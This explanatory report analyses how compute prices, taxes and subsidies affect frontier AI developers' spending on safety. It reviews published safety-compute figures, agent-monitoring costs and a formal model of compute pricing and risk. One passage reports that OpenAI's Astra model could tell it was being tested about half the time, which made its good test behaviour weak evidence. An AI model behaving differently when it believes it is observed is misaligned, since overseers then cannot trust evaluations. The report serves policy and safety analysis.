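# How tax, labour and compute-price policies affect frontier AI developers' spending on safety

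## What safety spending is, and which policies are not aimed at it

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers buy or rent specialised chips, compete with one another for researchers, pay large electricity bills and owe tax on any profit. Governments affect all of these costs when they tax profits, restrict chip exports, limit visas and refund part of firms' research spending, usually for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI. Developers use the same budget to pay for work that keeps their systems from causing serious harm.

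A tariff that raised chip prices by 20 percent, or a wider tax break for research, could lead a frontier developer to do more safety work or less. More expensive chips leave less money for everything, including safety. They also slow capability research, which is meant to make models more powerful, and may push a developer towards projects that need more people and fewer chips. A wider tax break makes both safety and capability research cheaper. The effect of either policy on safety work also depends on what one counts as safety work.

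### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is the money, compute and staff time that a developer uses to make its systems less likely to cause serious harm. (Compute is the processing capacity used to train, study and run AI models.) The most familiar part is research. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers intend, and interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Staff and outside evaluators also test models for dangerous abilities before release.

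Once a model is running, other programs check customers' requests for misuse and monitor the AI agents that do the developer's own engineering. Anthropic had about 30,000 such agents working at once in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. Developers also spend money on security because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without any safeguards.

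Delay can also be a form of safety spending, although accountants wouldn't record it as a safety expense. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez of the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours described how OpenAI found that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers. The revenue a developer forgoes by waiting is safety spending if safety is the reason for the wait, but not if a launch slips because chips arrive late.

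Outsiders can rarely be sure why a developer made a costly choice. Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a critic by listing costly choices the company had made, including delaying the Mythos model and filtering biology-related use very strictly. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were substantial but thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of these choices.

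Safety spending is hard to identify in company accounts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, sorts developers' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety, which can fall under any of the four. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic measured the share of its research compute that went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reported that the share was 6 percent for one week in July and that it included work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests. Such a figure leaves out revenue lost to delay and most staff costs.

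Training that makes a model both more useful and better behaved is the hardest spending to classify, because it could count as either safety or product development. The standard example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on people's judgements of its answers so that it would follow instructions. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), guessed that this cost roughly 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. In human comparisons, people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

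*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) offers one way to classify work that serves both safety and capabilities. It proposes that companies publish how they use their compute so that auditors can verify a slowdown, and it counts any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if the work also helps safety. The rule suits auditors because a company can't reduce its reported capabilities research by relabelling it. Dean and Larsen concede that many edge cases remain. Under this rule, none of the spending on InstructGPT would count as safety spending. That seems too strict, but counting all of it would be worse, because OpenAI had ample commercial reason to build a model that does what customers ask, so the spending reveals little about its willingness to pay for safety.

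To study how prices and taxes affect safety effort, it is better to count only what a developer buys beyond what it would have bought anyway for commercial reasons. Training that pays for itself in sales is product development, while extra rounds of training or testing that customers never asked for are safety spending. Any company would protect its trade secrets to some degree, so only security spending beyond that level counts. Nobody can observe what a company would have done otherwise, so every published figure depends on someone's judgement.

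The test also counts costs that fall outside safety teams' budgets. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, suggests that companies might agree to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Nine-tenths of the resulting compute bill would be a cost of safety, and all of it would be recorded in the ordinary training budget.

### "Safety tax" does not mean a tax

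Researchers call the performance that a developer gives up for safety the "safety tax" or "alignment tax", though it is not paid to a government. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because it covers developers' time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money. The tax is zero if an aligned system performs just as well as an unaligned one, in which case there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. It is highest if aligning the system destroys all its usefulness.

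Leike divides the alignment tax into lost performance, the cost of the alignment work and the time it takes. He would measure lost performance by the extra compute an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one needs twice the compute, so the tax is 100 percent. The time can fall with practice. OpenAI took about nine months to put GPT-3 through its alignment pipeline, but by the time Leike wrote, it could get a good model through within three.

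The tax can also be zero or negative. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines it geometrically, treating a model's internal state as a point in space, with one direction for safer behaviour and others for particular capabilities. The tax rate τ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions. If training may shift the model by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain possible without losing capability is B√(1−τ). At τ = 0.36, that is 80 percent of the largest gain possible overall. A capability improvement that already points partly towards safety adds to the safety gain, which Young calls a negative tax.

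The construction assumes that safety and capability are straight-line directions inside a model. Because τ is a square, it equals 1 both when safety directly opposes a capability and when the two coincide and improve together, so τ alone can't show which case a developer faces.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, the main formal study of compute prices and safety, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) use "safety tax" in this sense of cost to the developer. They also use a clearer term, safety-performance trade-off, for the degree to which making a system more capable makes it harder to keep safe. They allow that this trade-off can vanish. In the market for self-driving cars, for example, safety is part of performance because few people would buy a fast but unsafe car.

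A literal tax appears in the same literature. On the last page of a 2025 paper about how much to spend on reducing AI risk, Jones asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, should fund safety research, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

### Which policies are aimed at safety

A targeted rule is a policy whose duties, penalties or rewards depend on what a developer does about safety. A non-targeted policy changes a developer's costs or income regardless of what the developer does about safety. Whatever legislators intended, a policy is non-targeted if it treats two developers alike when they buy the same chips, employ the same number of people and earn the same profit, but differ in how much care they take over safety.

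A tax on compute is non-targeted even if a parliament passes it because its members fear powerful AI. Careful and careless developers pay the same rate per chip, and a careful developer that runs additional tests needs more chips and so pays more tax. Exempting chips that run safety tests would make the tax targeted, because the bill would then depend on the developer's conduct. In the GPU tax that Jones asked about, the levy is non-targeted, but grants from the proceeds to developers that do safety research would be targeted.

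An export control on advanced chips typically depends on how powerful the chip is and where the buyer is located. It treats two buyers of the same chip in the same country alike, however well they test their models, so it is non-targeted even if policymakers justify it by citing AI risk. Such a control can still include a targeted condition, such as granting a licence only to buyers who prove they can protect model weights from theft, which rewards one kind of safety spending.

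Free compute that a government reserves for safety research is targeted, even if the government's real aim is to fill an underused national data centre, because a developer gets it only by doing the research. The subsidy could still lead to no extra safety work, because a developer could use the free chips for safety experiments it already meant to run and move its own chips to capability research. Anthropic, for example, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a filing that Gan quotes.

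Subsidies for a favoured company are harder to classify. A government might sell cheap compute to a developer because it has a reputation for caution. If the discount doesn't depend on what the company does next, it is non-targeted once granted, and the company can spend the savings on anything. McKay Jensen's summary of his paper with Emery-Xu and Trager, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, compares plain price changes with a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. Jensen judged plain price changes unpromising and the conditional discount "probably much better". He was still studying the conditional discount at the time, so his judgement of it is an expectation rather than a result of the model.

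Several proposals from 2026 are targeted in this sense but would not necessarily raise safety spending. The AI Futures Project wants minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. The Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, would give companies incentives to move resources out of automated AI research once that research crosses a risk threshold. Companies could move those resources into making such research safer, or into serving customers and building applications. A company that chose to serve more customers would satisfy the policy but might not spend any more on safety.

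### How a change in prices reaches the safety budget

A price effect is a change in what someone buys because one thing has become more expensive relative to another, as when families buy more chicken because only beef prices have risen. An income effect is a change that comes from having more or less money overall, as when a family eats out more often after a pay rise. An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another, as the percentage change in the first when the second rises by one percent. If a 10 percent rise in bus fares cuts journeys by 4 percent, the elasticity of journeys with respect to fares is −0.4.

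Higher chip prices have both a price effect and an income effect on safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability project and a safety project each cost $100 million. Chips account for $80 million of the capability project and $40 million of the safety project, and staff for the rest. If chip prices rise by 20 percent, the capability project costs $116 million and the safety project $108 million. The safety project is now about 7 percent cheaper than the capability project, so the price effect favours it. But the developer's budget now buys less of both, so the income effect works against the safety project.

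The assumption that safety work needs fewer chips has some support. Anthropic noted, as Business Today reported, that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. But the assumption fits monitoring badly, because a classifier that checks customers' requests uses compute all day. Dean and Larsen give an example of a made-up disclosure in which such classifiers take 4 percent of all compute, as much as all the research that does not advance capabilities. Higher chip prices could therefore favour interpretability research and reduce monitoring within the same company. A research tax break may have a similar effect if it covers laboratory work but not running monitors on released models.

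Safety spending can also rise while the amount of work it pays for falls. Suppose a safety team rents 1,000 chip-hours a day at $2 each. The price rises 20 percent to $2.40, and the team cuts its use to 900 hours (a price elasticity of −0.5). Its daily bill rises 8 percent, from $2,000 to $2,160, even though it does 10 percent less computing.

The safety share, which is safety spending as a fraction of some stated total, can move differently again. In Gan's main scenario, a developer's compute doubles every six months and 5 percent of it goes to safety, so safety compute also doubles every six months even though the share stays constant. Safety compute can grow even if the share falls. For example, a developer with 100,000 chips might use 5,000 for safety and 50,000 for capability research. If six months later it has 200,000 chips and uses 4 percent of them for safety and half for capability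 research, safety compute has grown by 60 percent, to 8,000 chips. Capability research has doubled, so the number of capability chips per safety chip has risen from 10 to 12.5. The company can truthfully announce a large increase in safety compute even though the safety share has fallen.

Neither number measures whether the systems became safer. OpenAI's pause over Astra allowed more testing, but according to Rodriguez, the testers found that about half the time the model could tell it was being tested, so its good behaviour in the tests was weak evidence of how it would behave outside them.

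## How much frontier developers spend on safety

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for the compute they give to safety, but neither has published a total in dollars. They measured different things, so nobody can tell from their figures which company does more.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic's figure of about 6 percent covers the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 and is a share of research compute only. It excludes the chips used to answer customers' requests, which accounted for about 27 percent of the company's compute costs in the first half of the year. As a share of all compute, the same safety work comes to roughly 4.4 percent. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to safety monitoring. Those percentages are shares of research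 compute rather than of all computing resources, and they cover more safety work than monitoring.

Anthropic called the estimate conservative. Aditya Soni of Reuters reported that the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. An experiment that made a model's reasoning both more accurate and easier to check might therefore add nothing to the safety share.

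The 6 percent estimate is a conservative measure of all the compute that helps safety, but it may overstate how much Anthropic buys beyond its commercial needs. Customers don't want a model that leaks their data or deletes their files, so the company would run some of its safety tests even if it cared only about sales, and the estimate may well include those tests.

Stricter rules would count a smaller share of spending as safety. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, a project that mainly served safety but helped capabilities a little would not count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also favour a strict definition, because they would rather label harmless work as capabilities work than miss something that speeds up AI progress. They exempt "narrow safety activities", but suggest that dropping the exemption would make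 the definition easier to apply. Regulators who want to slow capability research might reasonably accept that, but the resulting figures would be of very little use for measuring safety effort.

A company's reported safety share depends as much on the total it is measured against as on the rule for what counts as safety. In a hypothetical disclosure from Dean and Larsen, capability research takes 64 percent of a company's compute, while other research and misuse classifiers take 4 percent each. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the other research is safety research, the company could truthfully report that safety takes 4 percent of all compute, 5.9 percent of research compute, or, counting the classifiers, 8 percent of all compute.

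A single week is also a short sample, because a large training run can occupy many of a developer's chips for weeks, which lowers the safety share even if the safety teams' work doesn't change. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which an outside auditor would check. They estimate that, with extra precautions, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent when companies try to mislead them. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share.

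Anthropic produced these figures itself. In the post that published them, it said it planned to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measures like these. It also expected the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down, so the July share describes Anthropic while it was still racing other developers.

Compute is a poor guide to how many people work on safety, because safety research often needs less of it than large training runs, as Infobae reported. If each safety researcher uses half as much compute as each capability researcher, and safety's share of compute is 6 percent, then about 11 percent of the researchers work on safety. If each safety researcher uses a quarter as much, about 20 percent do. Anthropic's actual ratio of compute use between the two groups isn't public.

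### What the 12 percent measures

Alongside the 6 percent, Anthropic gave a figure of about 12 percent, which news outlets have read in two ways. Soni, Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) and *אנתרופיק מציגה* in the Israeli business daily Globes took it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carries out itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* took it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research, in which case it doesn't measure safety work.

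The safety reading has much better support than the EconoTimes reading. Reuters, Infobae and Globes all adopted it within about a day of Anthropic's announcement, whereas EconoTimes published its version more than five weeks later. Bloomberg's looser range of 6 to 12 percent "depending on the type of research being done" also fits the safety reading. The EconoTimes reading has some basis, because its article noted that Anthropic had discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would want to know how much the agents use.

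If the safety reading is right, AI-driven research used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12 percent of half is 6 percent of the whole. The rest of the research would also have been less focused on safety than the AI-driven part. If AI-driven research used a quarter of the research compute, for example, safety would have taken only 4 percent of the remainder.

The safety share may be lower outside AI-driven research because the largest training runs, which are mostly capability work, fall there. Another possible reason is that safety researchers hand more of their work to agents than capability researchers do. If safety work is easier to automate, it could gain more than capability research as agents improve, but the gap is not evidence of this if it only reflects where the largest training runs fall.

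Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data might not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. The 12 percent figure doesn't answer that question either, because it measures how much compute was used for safety research, not how much progress was made. An agent could use a great deal of compute on safety experiments from which its developers learn very little.

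### OpenAI's monitors and the compute it moved

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work. The system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra cost.

The 20 percent is therefore relative to the compute used for the monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's compute. If the monitored work takes a tenth of the company's compute, the monitors add 2 percent to the total, and if it takes half, they add 10 percent. OpenAI has not said how much work the system covers. Monitoring makes up one-sixth of the final bill for that work, because it adds $20 to a job that used to cost $100.

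Monitoring costs grow with the amount of work that agents do, whether or not the agents misbehave. In August, Anthropic's monitors screened more than a billion decisions by the company's agents and, by Soni's account, blocked about one in 47,000, but the company had to pay for every check. If agents take on twice as much work, the monitoring bill roughly doubles unless the monitors become cheaper to run or the company checks a smaller share of the agents' actions.

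It isn't clear whether Anthropic counted these monitors in its 6 percent. If it didn't, its total safety compute was higher than that figure suggests, possibly much higher if the monitors used about as much compute as OpenAI's.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a broader figure when he told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10 percent of compute had moved to safety work. OpenAI's total safety share should be higher, because this figure excludes what it was already spending. It is also unclear whether Chen meant all of OpenAI's compute or only its research compute. If half of all compute goes to research, the move was worth 10 to 20 percent of research compute in the first case and 2.5 to 5 percent of all compute in the second. The new monitors may account for part of the move, so adding Chen's figure to the cost of monitoring could count some compute twice.

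As part of its pause over Astra, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models bound for release. Constantin reports that the company ran smaller training jobs and evaluations in the meantime to test its safeguards, so the chips were not necessarily idle. Those tests would count as safety work in a compute account.

### The 20 percent pledge and the one-third proposal

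In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. In May 2024 both men resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never came close to receiving 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

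The pledge was smaller than it sounded, even if OpenAI had kept it, because it covered 20 percent of the compute "secured to date" in 2023 and the company's total kept growing. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 percent of the total by July 2026. If it doubled every six months, as in Gan's main scenario for a developer's growth, the share would be 0.3 percent. The wording also left unclear whether the team would get the full 20 percent each year or spread it over the four years.

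OpenAI's pledge also shows why an announcement is weak evidence of spending. OpenAI promised a percentage but set no schedule and gave outsiders no way to check it. Anthropic's 6 percent is smaller, but it describes compute that the company says it used.

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a much higher share in *Science* in 2024, calling on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their proposal includes spending on staff, and "ethical use" covers work that Anthropic's figure may leave out, but these differences probably don't explain the gap. If compute took 70 percent of a developer's research budget and staff took the rest, a developer that gave safety 6 percent of its compute would have to spend 97 percent of its staff budget on safety to reach one-third overall. Anthropic could get closer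 by counting research that serves safety and capability equally, but nobody outside the company knows how much of that research it does.

The one-third target is also a judgement about priorities, and nobody has measured how much a given share of spending improves safety. A developer could spend less than a third and still do enough if the problems turn out to be easy, and meeting the target doesn't guarantee success.

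| Figure | What it is a share of | Period | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% | Anthropic's compute for AI research and development | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| About 12% | The part of that compute used for AI-driven research (the better-supported reading) | Same week | Anthropic |
| About 20%, added on top | Compute cost of the work OpenAI's new monitors cover | From August 2026 | OpenAI |
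| 5–10%, moved to safety | OpenAI's compute, all or research only | 2026 | Mark Chen |
| 20%, pledged | Compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Four years from July 2023 | OpenAI |
| At least one-third, proposed | AI research budgets of companies and public funders | No set period | Bengio and co-authors |

### Turning a share into dollars

Anthropic's draft prospectus, the document a company prepares before selling shares to the public, gave no total for safety spending. US accounting rules require companies to report their research and development spending, but not how much of it goes to safety. Anthropic has since filed publicly with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, as *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* noted on 27 October 2026.

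The accounts still allow a rough estimate. Anthropic's compute cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, and about 73 percent of that went to purposes other than serving customers. If safety took 6 percent of that part, it cost about $0.39 billion:

$8.95 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ $0.39 billion

The $8.95 billion is an accounting cost. Accountants spread the price of equipment over several years, so the figure for any six months can differ from the cash a company paid or from the cost of renting the same chips. Anthropic's compute is a single pool, so no invoice shows what the safety teams' share cost. If those teams use older, cheaper chips than the ones that train new models, the estimate is too high.

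Some of the compute that doesn't serve customers isn't used for research either. Some chips sit idle, some staff use models for office work, and the accounts may or may not count misuse classifiers as part of serving customers. If 7 percent of all compute was idle, as in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, and the 73 percent included that idle compute, the estimate would fall to about $0.35 billion.

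The 6 percent is the weakest part of the calculation because Anthropic measured it in mid-July, after the half-year had ended, and a company growing this fast can change how it uses its chips within months. Epoch AI cites a December 2025 projection in which Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion in 2025 on $4.5 billion of revenue, before items such as interest, tax and depreciation. That implies costs of about $9.7 billion for the whole year, not much more than the company spent on compute alone in the next six months. "About 6 percent" could also mean anything from 5.5 to 6.5 percent, which would put the estimate between $0.36 billion and $0.42 billion.

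These errors could partly cancel out or add up, so it is safer to say that Anthropic spent a few hundred million dollars on safety compute in the half-year. The estimate leaves out safety researchers' pay because Epoch AI can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending. One-third of the compute that didn't serve customers would have cost about $2.2 billion, more than five times the estimate.

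By this estimate, a 20 percent rise in compute prices would have added about $80 million to the cost of Anthropic's safety compute over the same half-year, if the company had kept all its safety work going. That is small compared with its compute bill of $8.95 billion, but the price rise would have added nearly $1.8 billion to that bill, and safety teams would have had to compete with the rest of the company for the remaining money.

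### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have published no comparable figure for safety's share of their compute, staff or research budgets. Google and Meta publish audited accounts, but these cover businesses far larger than frontier AI and don't report safety research separately.

Safety ratings can't substitute for data on safety spending. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the other companies it grades. It covers risk assessment, governance and information sharing, among other areas, and its company survey includes nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams. A company can improve its grade at almost no cost by publishing a policy it already follows, while a large research team may do little for the grade if the company keeps its work secret.

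Research output offers another rough comparison, this time including Google. *How much of AI labs research is safety* collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then tracked the safety share of each company's output over time.

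Publications are weak evidence of spending, though. A short post counts as much as a paper that took a year and thousands of chips, and the purpose of the work may not be clear from its title. Developers also have good commercial reasons to keep their best capability research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety research, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their spending. According to the analysis, the difference between DeepMind and the other two should be discounted because DeepMind's list consists of papers and the others' lists of blog posts.

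## What happens to safety when compute costs every developer more

A tariff or chip shortage that raises every frontier developer's compute costs by the same proportion gives none of them an advantage. Because they can all afford less compute, each can do less capability research without falling behind. Less capable systems may also be easier to keep safe. But developers also have less compute for safety work, so the overall effect on safety depends on whether that loss outweighs the benefits of less capability research.

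Jensen and colleagues built their 2023 model to study how safety changes when compute costs every developer more. Their main result depends on how fast compute improves performance, how fast it improves safety, and how much harder safety becomes as systems grow more capable.

### How the model works

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between safety and performance, meaning how capable its system is. Performance, p, grows with the compute spent on it, Xₚ:

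p = B × Xₚ^β

B is a constant for the developer's productivity. β is the elasticity of performance with respect to compute, so at β = 0.5 a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this form, a power law, because experiments had shown that the performance of neural networks tends to follow one as compute grows.

Safety, s, grows with the compute spent on it, Xₛ, but may fall as the system becomes more capable:

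s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and α have the same roles for safety as B and β have for performance, and θ (theta) measures the trade-off between safety and performance. At θ = 1, a 1 percent rise in performance lowers safety, s, by about 1 percent unless the developer spends more on safety. At θ = 0, performance does not affect safety, and when θ is negative, higher performance improves it.

In this model, s is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. If s is 4, the developer has an 80 percent chance of not causing one, because 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8.

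The developers compete for a single prize, and the losers get nothing. A developer's chance of winning, q, is its performance divided by the combined performance of all developers. A developer that performs twice as well as its only rival has a two-in-three chance of winning.

Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. In their main version, any developer can cause a disaster, so σ (sigma), the chance that none does, is the product of each developer's chance of avoiding one. If two developers each have an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, σ is 64 percent. In the alternative version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so σ is the average of those chances, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. For the same two developers, σ is 80 percent. The main version suits dangers that any developer's models could pose, even during testing, while the alternative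 suits a danger that only the most advanced system poses.

In the main version, each developer chooses Xₛ and Xₚ to maximise its expected payoff:

payoff = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

The prize is worth 1, and the winner collects it only if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, every developer loses d, whoever caused it. The last term is the compute bill. Since d covers only the developer's own loss, harm to the public does not affect the developer's choice unless the developer pays for it.

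Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer can do better by changing only its own. They couldn't find a general formula for it, so they wrote a program that starts from a guess, works out each developer's best reply to the others' choices, and repeats this until the choices stop changing.

### When a higher price makes systems safer

With identical developers, a higher compute price raises the chance of a safe outcome if and only if θ is greater than α/β. This holds for both ways of combining risks. To see where the condition comes from, put the formula for performance into the formula for safety:

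s = (A / B^θ) × Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

Suppose a developer doubles the compute it uses for both safety and performance. The extra safety work multiplies the odds of safety by 2^α, and the extra performance divides them by 2^(θβ). If θβ > α, or equivalently θ > α/β, the developer is less safe with more compute and safer with less.

A sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the formal claim, its graph and the algebra all give θ > α/β.

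The condition also determines how fast safety compute must grow to keep the odds constant. If performance compute grows tenfold, safety compute must grow by a factor of 10^(θβ/α). With α = β = 0.5, that factor is about 32 at θ = 1.5 and about 3 at θ = 0.5. Jensen writes in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* that more expensive compute probably helps safety if safety research needs a growing share of compute as systems improve.

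In an example with α = β = 0.5 again, the price of compute doubles and each developer halves both uses. The odds of a safe outcome then rise by 19 percent if θ = 1.5, because 2^0.25 ≈ 1.19, and fall by 16 percent if θ = 0.5. A developer that started with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster ends up with about 83 percent in the first case and 77 percent in the second. Yet its dollar spending on safety does not change in either case, because it buys half as much compute at twice the price.

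Halving both uses is a simplification, because developers also respond to the change in risk. At a developer's best choice, the last dollar it spends on safety must add exactly one dollar to its expected payoff before the compute bill, and so must the last dollar it spends on performance. For two identical developers in the main version, those two conditions give:

r × Xₛ = ασ(½ + d) / (1 + s)

r × Xₚ = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + d) / (1 + s)]

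The left-hand sides are the dollars spent on safety and on performance. The price does not appear on the right, so a change in price would leave both budgets the same if the developer's systems stayed equally safe. But if the systems become safer, another dollar of safety work prevents less harm, so the developer moves money from safety to performance. If they become less safe, it moves money back to safety.

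The table shows two such developers before and after the price doubles, with α = β = 0.5 and d = 0, so that they lose only the prize in a disaster. These figures are a worked example from the equations, not results that Jensen and colleagues reported.

| | θ = 1.5 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's chance of avoiding disaster before the price rise | 80% | 80% |
| After it, if both uses of compute simply halve | 83% | 77% |
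| After it, once developers have also adjusted their budgets | 81% | 78% |
| Change in dollars spent on safety after that adjustment | −3% | +5% |
| Change in dollars spent on performance after that adjustment | +12% | −8% |

The adjustment makes the change in safety smaller but doesn't reverse it. In the main version with two identical developers, a reversal is impossible as long as θ is not negative and each developer is more likely than not to avoid disaster. Safety spending moves in the opposite direction to safety, so a regulator who judged the price rise by that spending would think it had failed at θ = 1.5, where systems became safer, and succeeded at θ = 0.5, where they became more dangerous.

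The effects are also small. A 20 percent price rise, which is more likely from a tariff than a doubling, would move the 80 percent chance by less than one percentage point in either direction, even before developers adjusted their budgets.

### What changes when the assumptions do

Developers in this model buy only compute. Jensen and colleagues justified this partly by arguing that firms can add or shed hardware faster than researchers. That seems reasonable over a few months, but over a few years a developer could respond to expensive chips by hiring more people at the going wage. Safety would then benefit if safety researchers could do more without chips than capability researchers could.

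Treating safety compute as a single input also hides a difference between research and monitoring. A developer that runs fewer agents because compute is expensive needs less monitoring, so it can use less safety compute and still watch each remaining action as closely as before. An interpretability team that loses half its chips can do less research, but the need for that research doesn't fall.

Developers in the model also choose only once, so it leaves out safety knowledge that builds up over time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. What safety researchers learn during that period protects every later AI model. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the baseline level cuts the danger at any given level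 of capability by about 64 percent.

In that setting, slower progress allows more time for learning, a benefit that a one-period model leaves out. Halving the compute for capability research stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 22.1, and the extra four months of learning reduce the danger at the end of the period by about a further 30 percent. At full speed, Gan's illustrative chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, and a one-month delay lowers it to about 73 percent.

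However, Gan's model makes assumptions that favour expensive compute. Learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, so a safety team with half as many chips learns just as fast if everyone else also has half as many. Gan also assumes, without estimating it, that half of baseline learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If losing half its chips instead slowed a safety team as much as losing half its share does in Gan's model, to about 85 percent of its former speed, the team would finish the longer takeoff period with only about 5 percent more knowledge than it would have had at the end of the shorter one. Delay can even increase the danger if systems of any capability pose the same constant danger while they run and training new ones adds none, because the exposure lasts longer.

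The assumption that the prize is fixed also matters. With d at zero, doubling the price of compute has the same effect on safety as halving the prize. If developers come to expect twice the profit from leading the industry, safety changes as though the price of compute had halved, and this could easily outweigh the effect of a tariff. Customers also pay more for better models even when every developer improves at once, so a price rise that slowed everyone would shrink the prize too, and developers would have less to lose from a disaster.

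The model also assumes that developers cannot enter or leave the race. A steep rise in compute prices might drive out the weakest, and in the model's main version, having fewer developers would by itself lower the risk of disaster. If each developer has an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them avoid it is 51 percent with three developers and 64 percent with two. Gan finds that adding developers makes each one race harder, so an exit may also ease the pressure on the rest. But much of the benefit could disappear if the most careful developer leaves.

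Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically rather than proving them. They picked combinations of values that seemed likely, solved for the equilibrium at each, and accepted a claim if it held every time. They call the results "robust observations about the model's behavior" and acknowledge that their program isn't guaranteed to converge. The lack of proof is a minor weakness for the single-price result, which the algebra also supports. It is more serious for their claims about giving different developers different prices, because the algebra supports those less.

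### Developers may not buy the cheapest safety

In the model, developers choose the mix of safety and performance that benefits them most. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* discusses when real developers behave this way. One example is a "rushed reasonable developer", which takes the risks seriously but fears what would happen if a careless rival caught up. It adopts whichever measures reduce risk most for their cost. A developer may also behave efficiently when its own staff press for safety, because the staff can choose what to ask for and check whether they got it.

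Many developers, though, take safety measures to satisfy someone else, such as a regulator, an outside assessor or worried employees. They choose the cheapest measures that will do so, and these may do little to reduce the risk. If chips became more expensive, such a developer would protect the tests it has to show outsiders and cut research that outsiders haven't heard of. It might use as much compute on safety as before, but less of it on the most useful work.

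Redwood Research also points out that a reasonable developer with more capability may spend more on safety. If a developer values extra progress less the faster it is already moving, then anything that speeds it up, including cheaper compute, makes it more willing to give up some speed for safety. This is a reason not to make compute expensive. How strong a reason it is depends on how far ahead a developer feels, and Redwood Research expects the effect to be weaker in practice because advances spread quickly between companies. Making compute cheap for everyone would also leave each developer's rivals as close as before.

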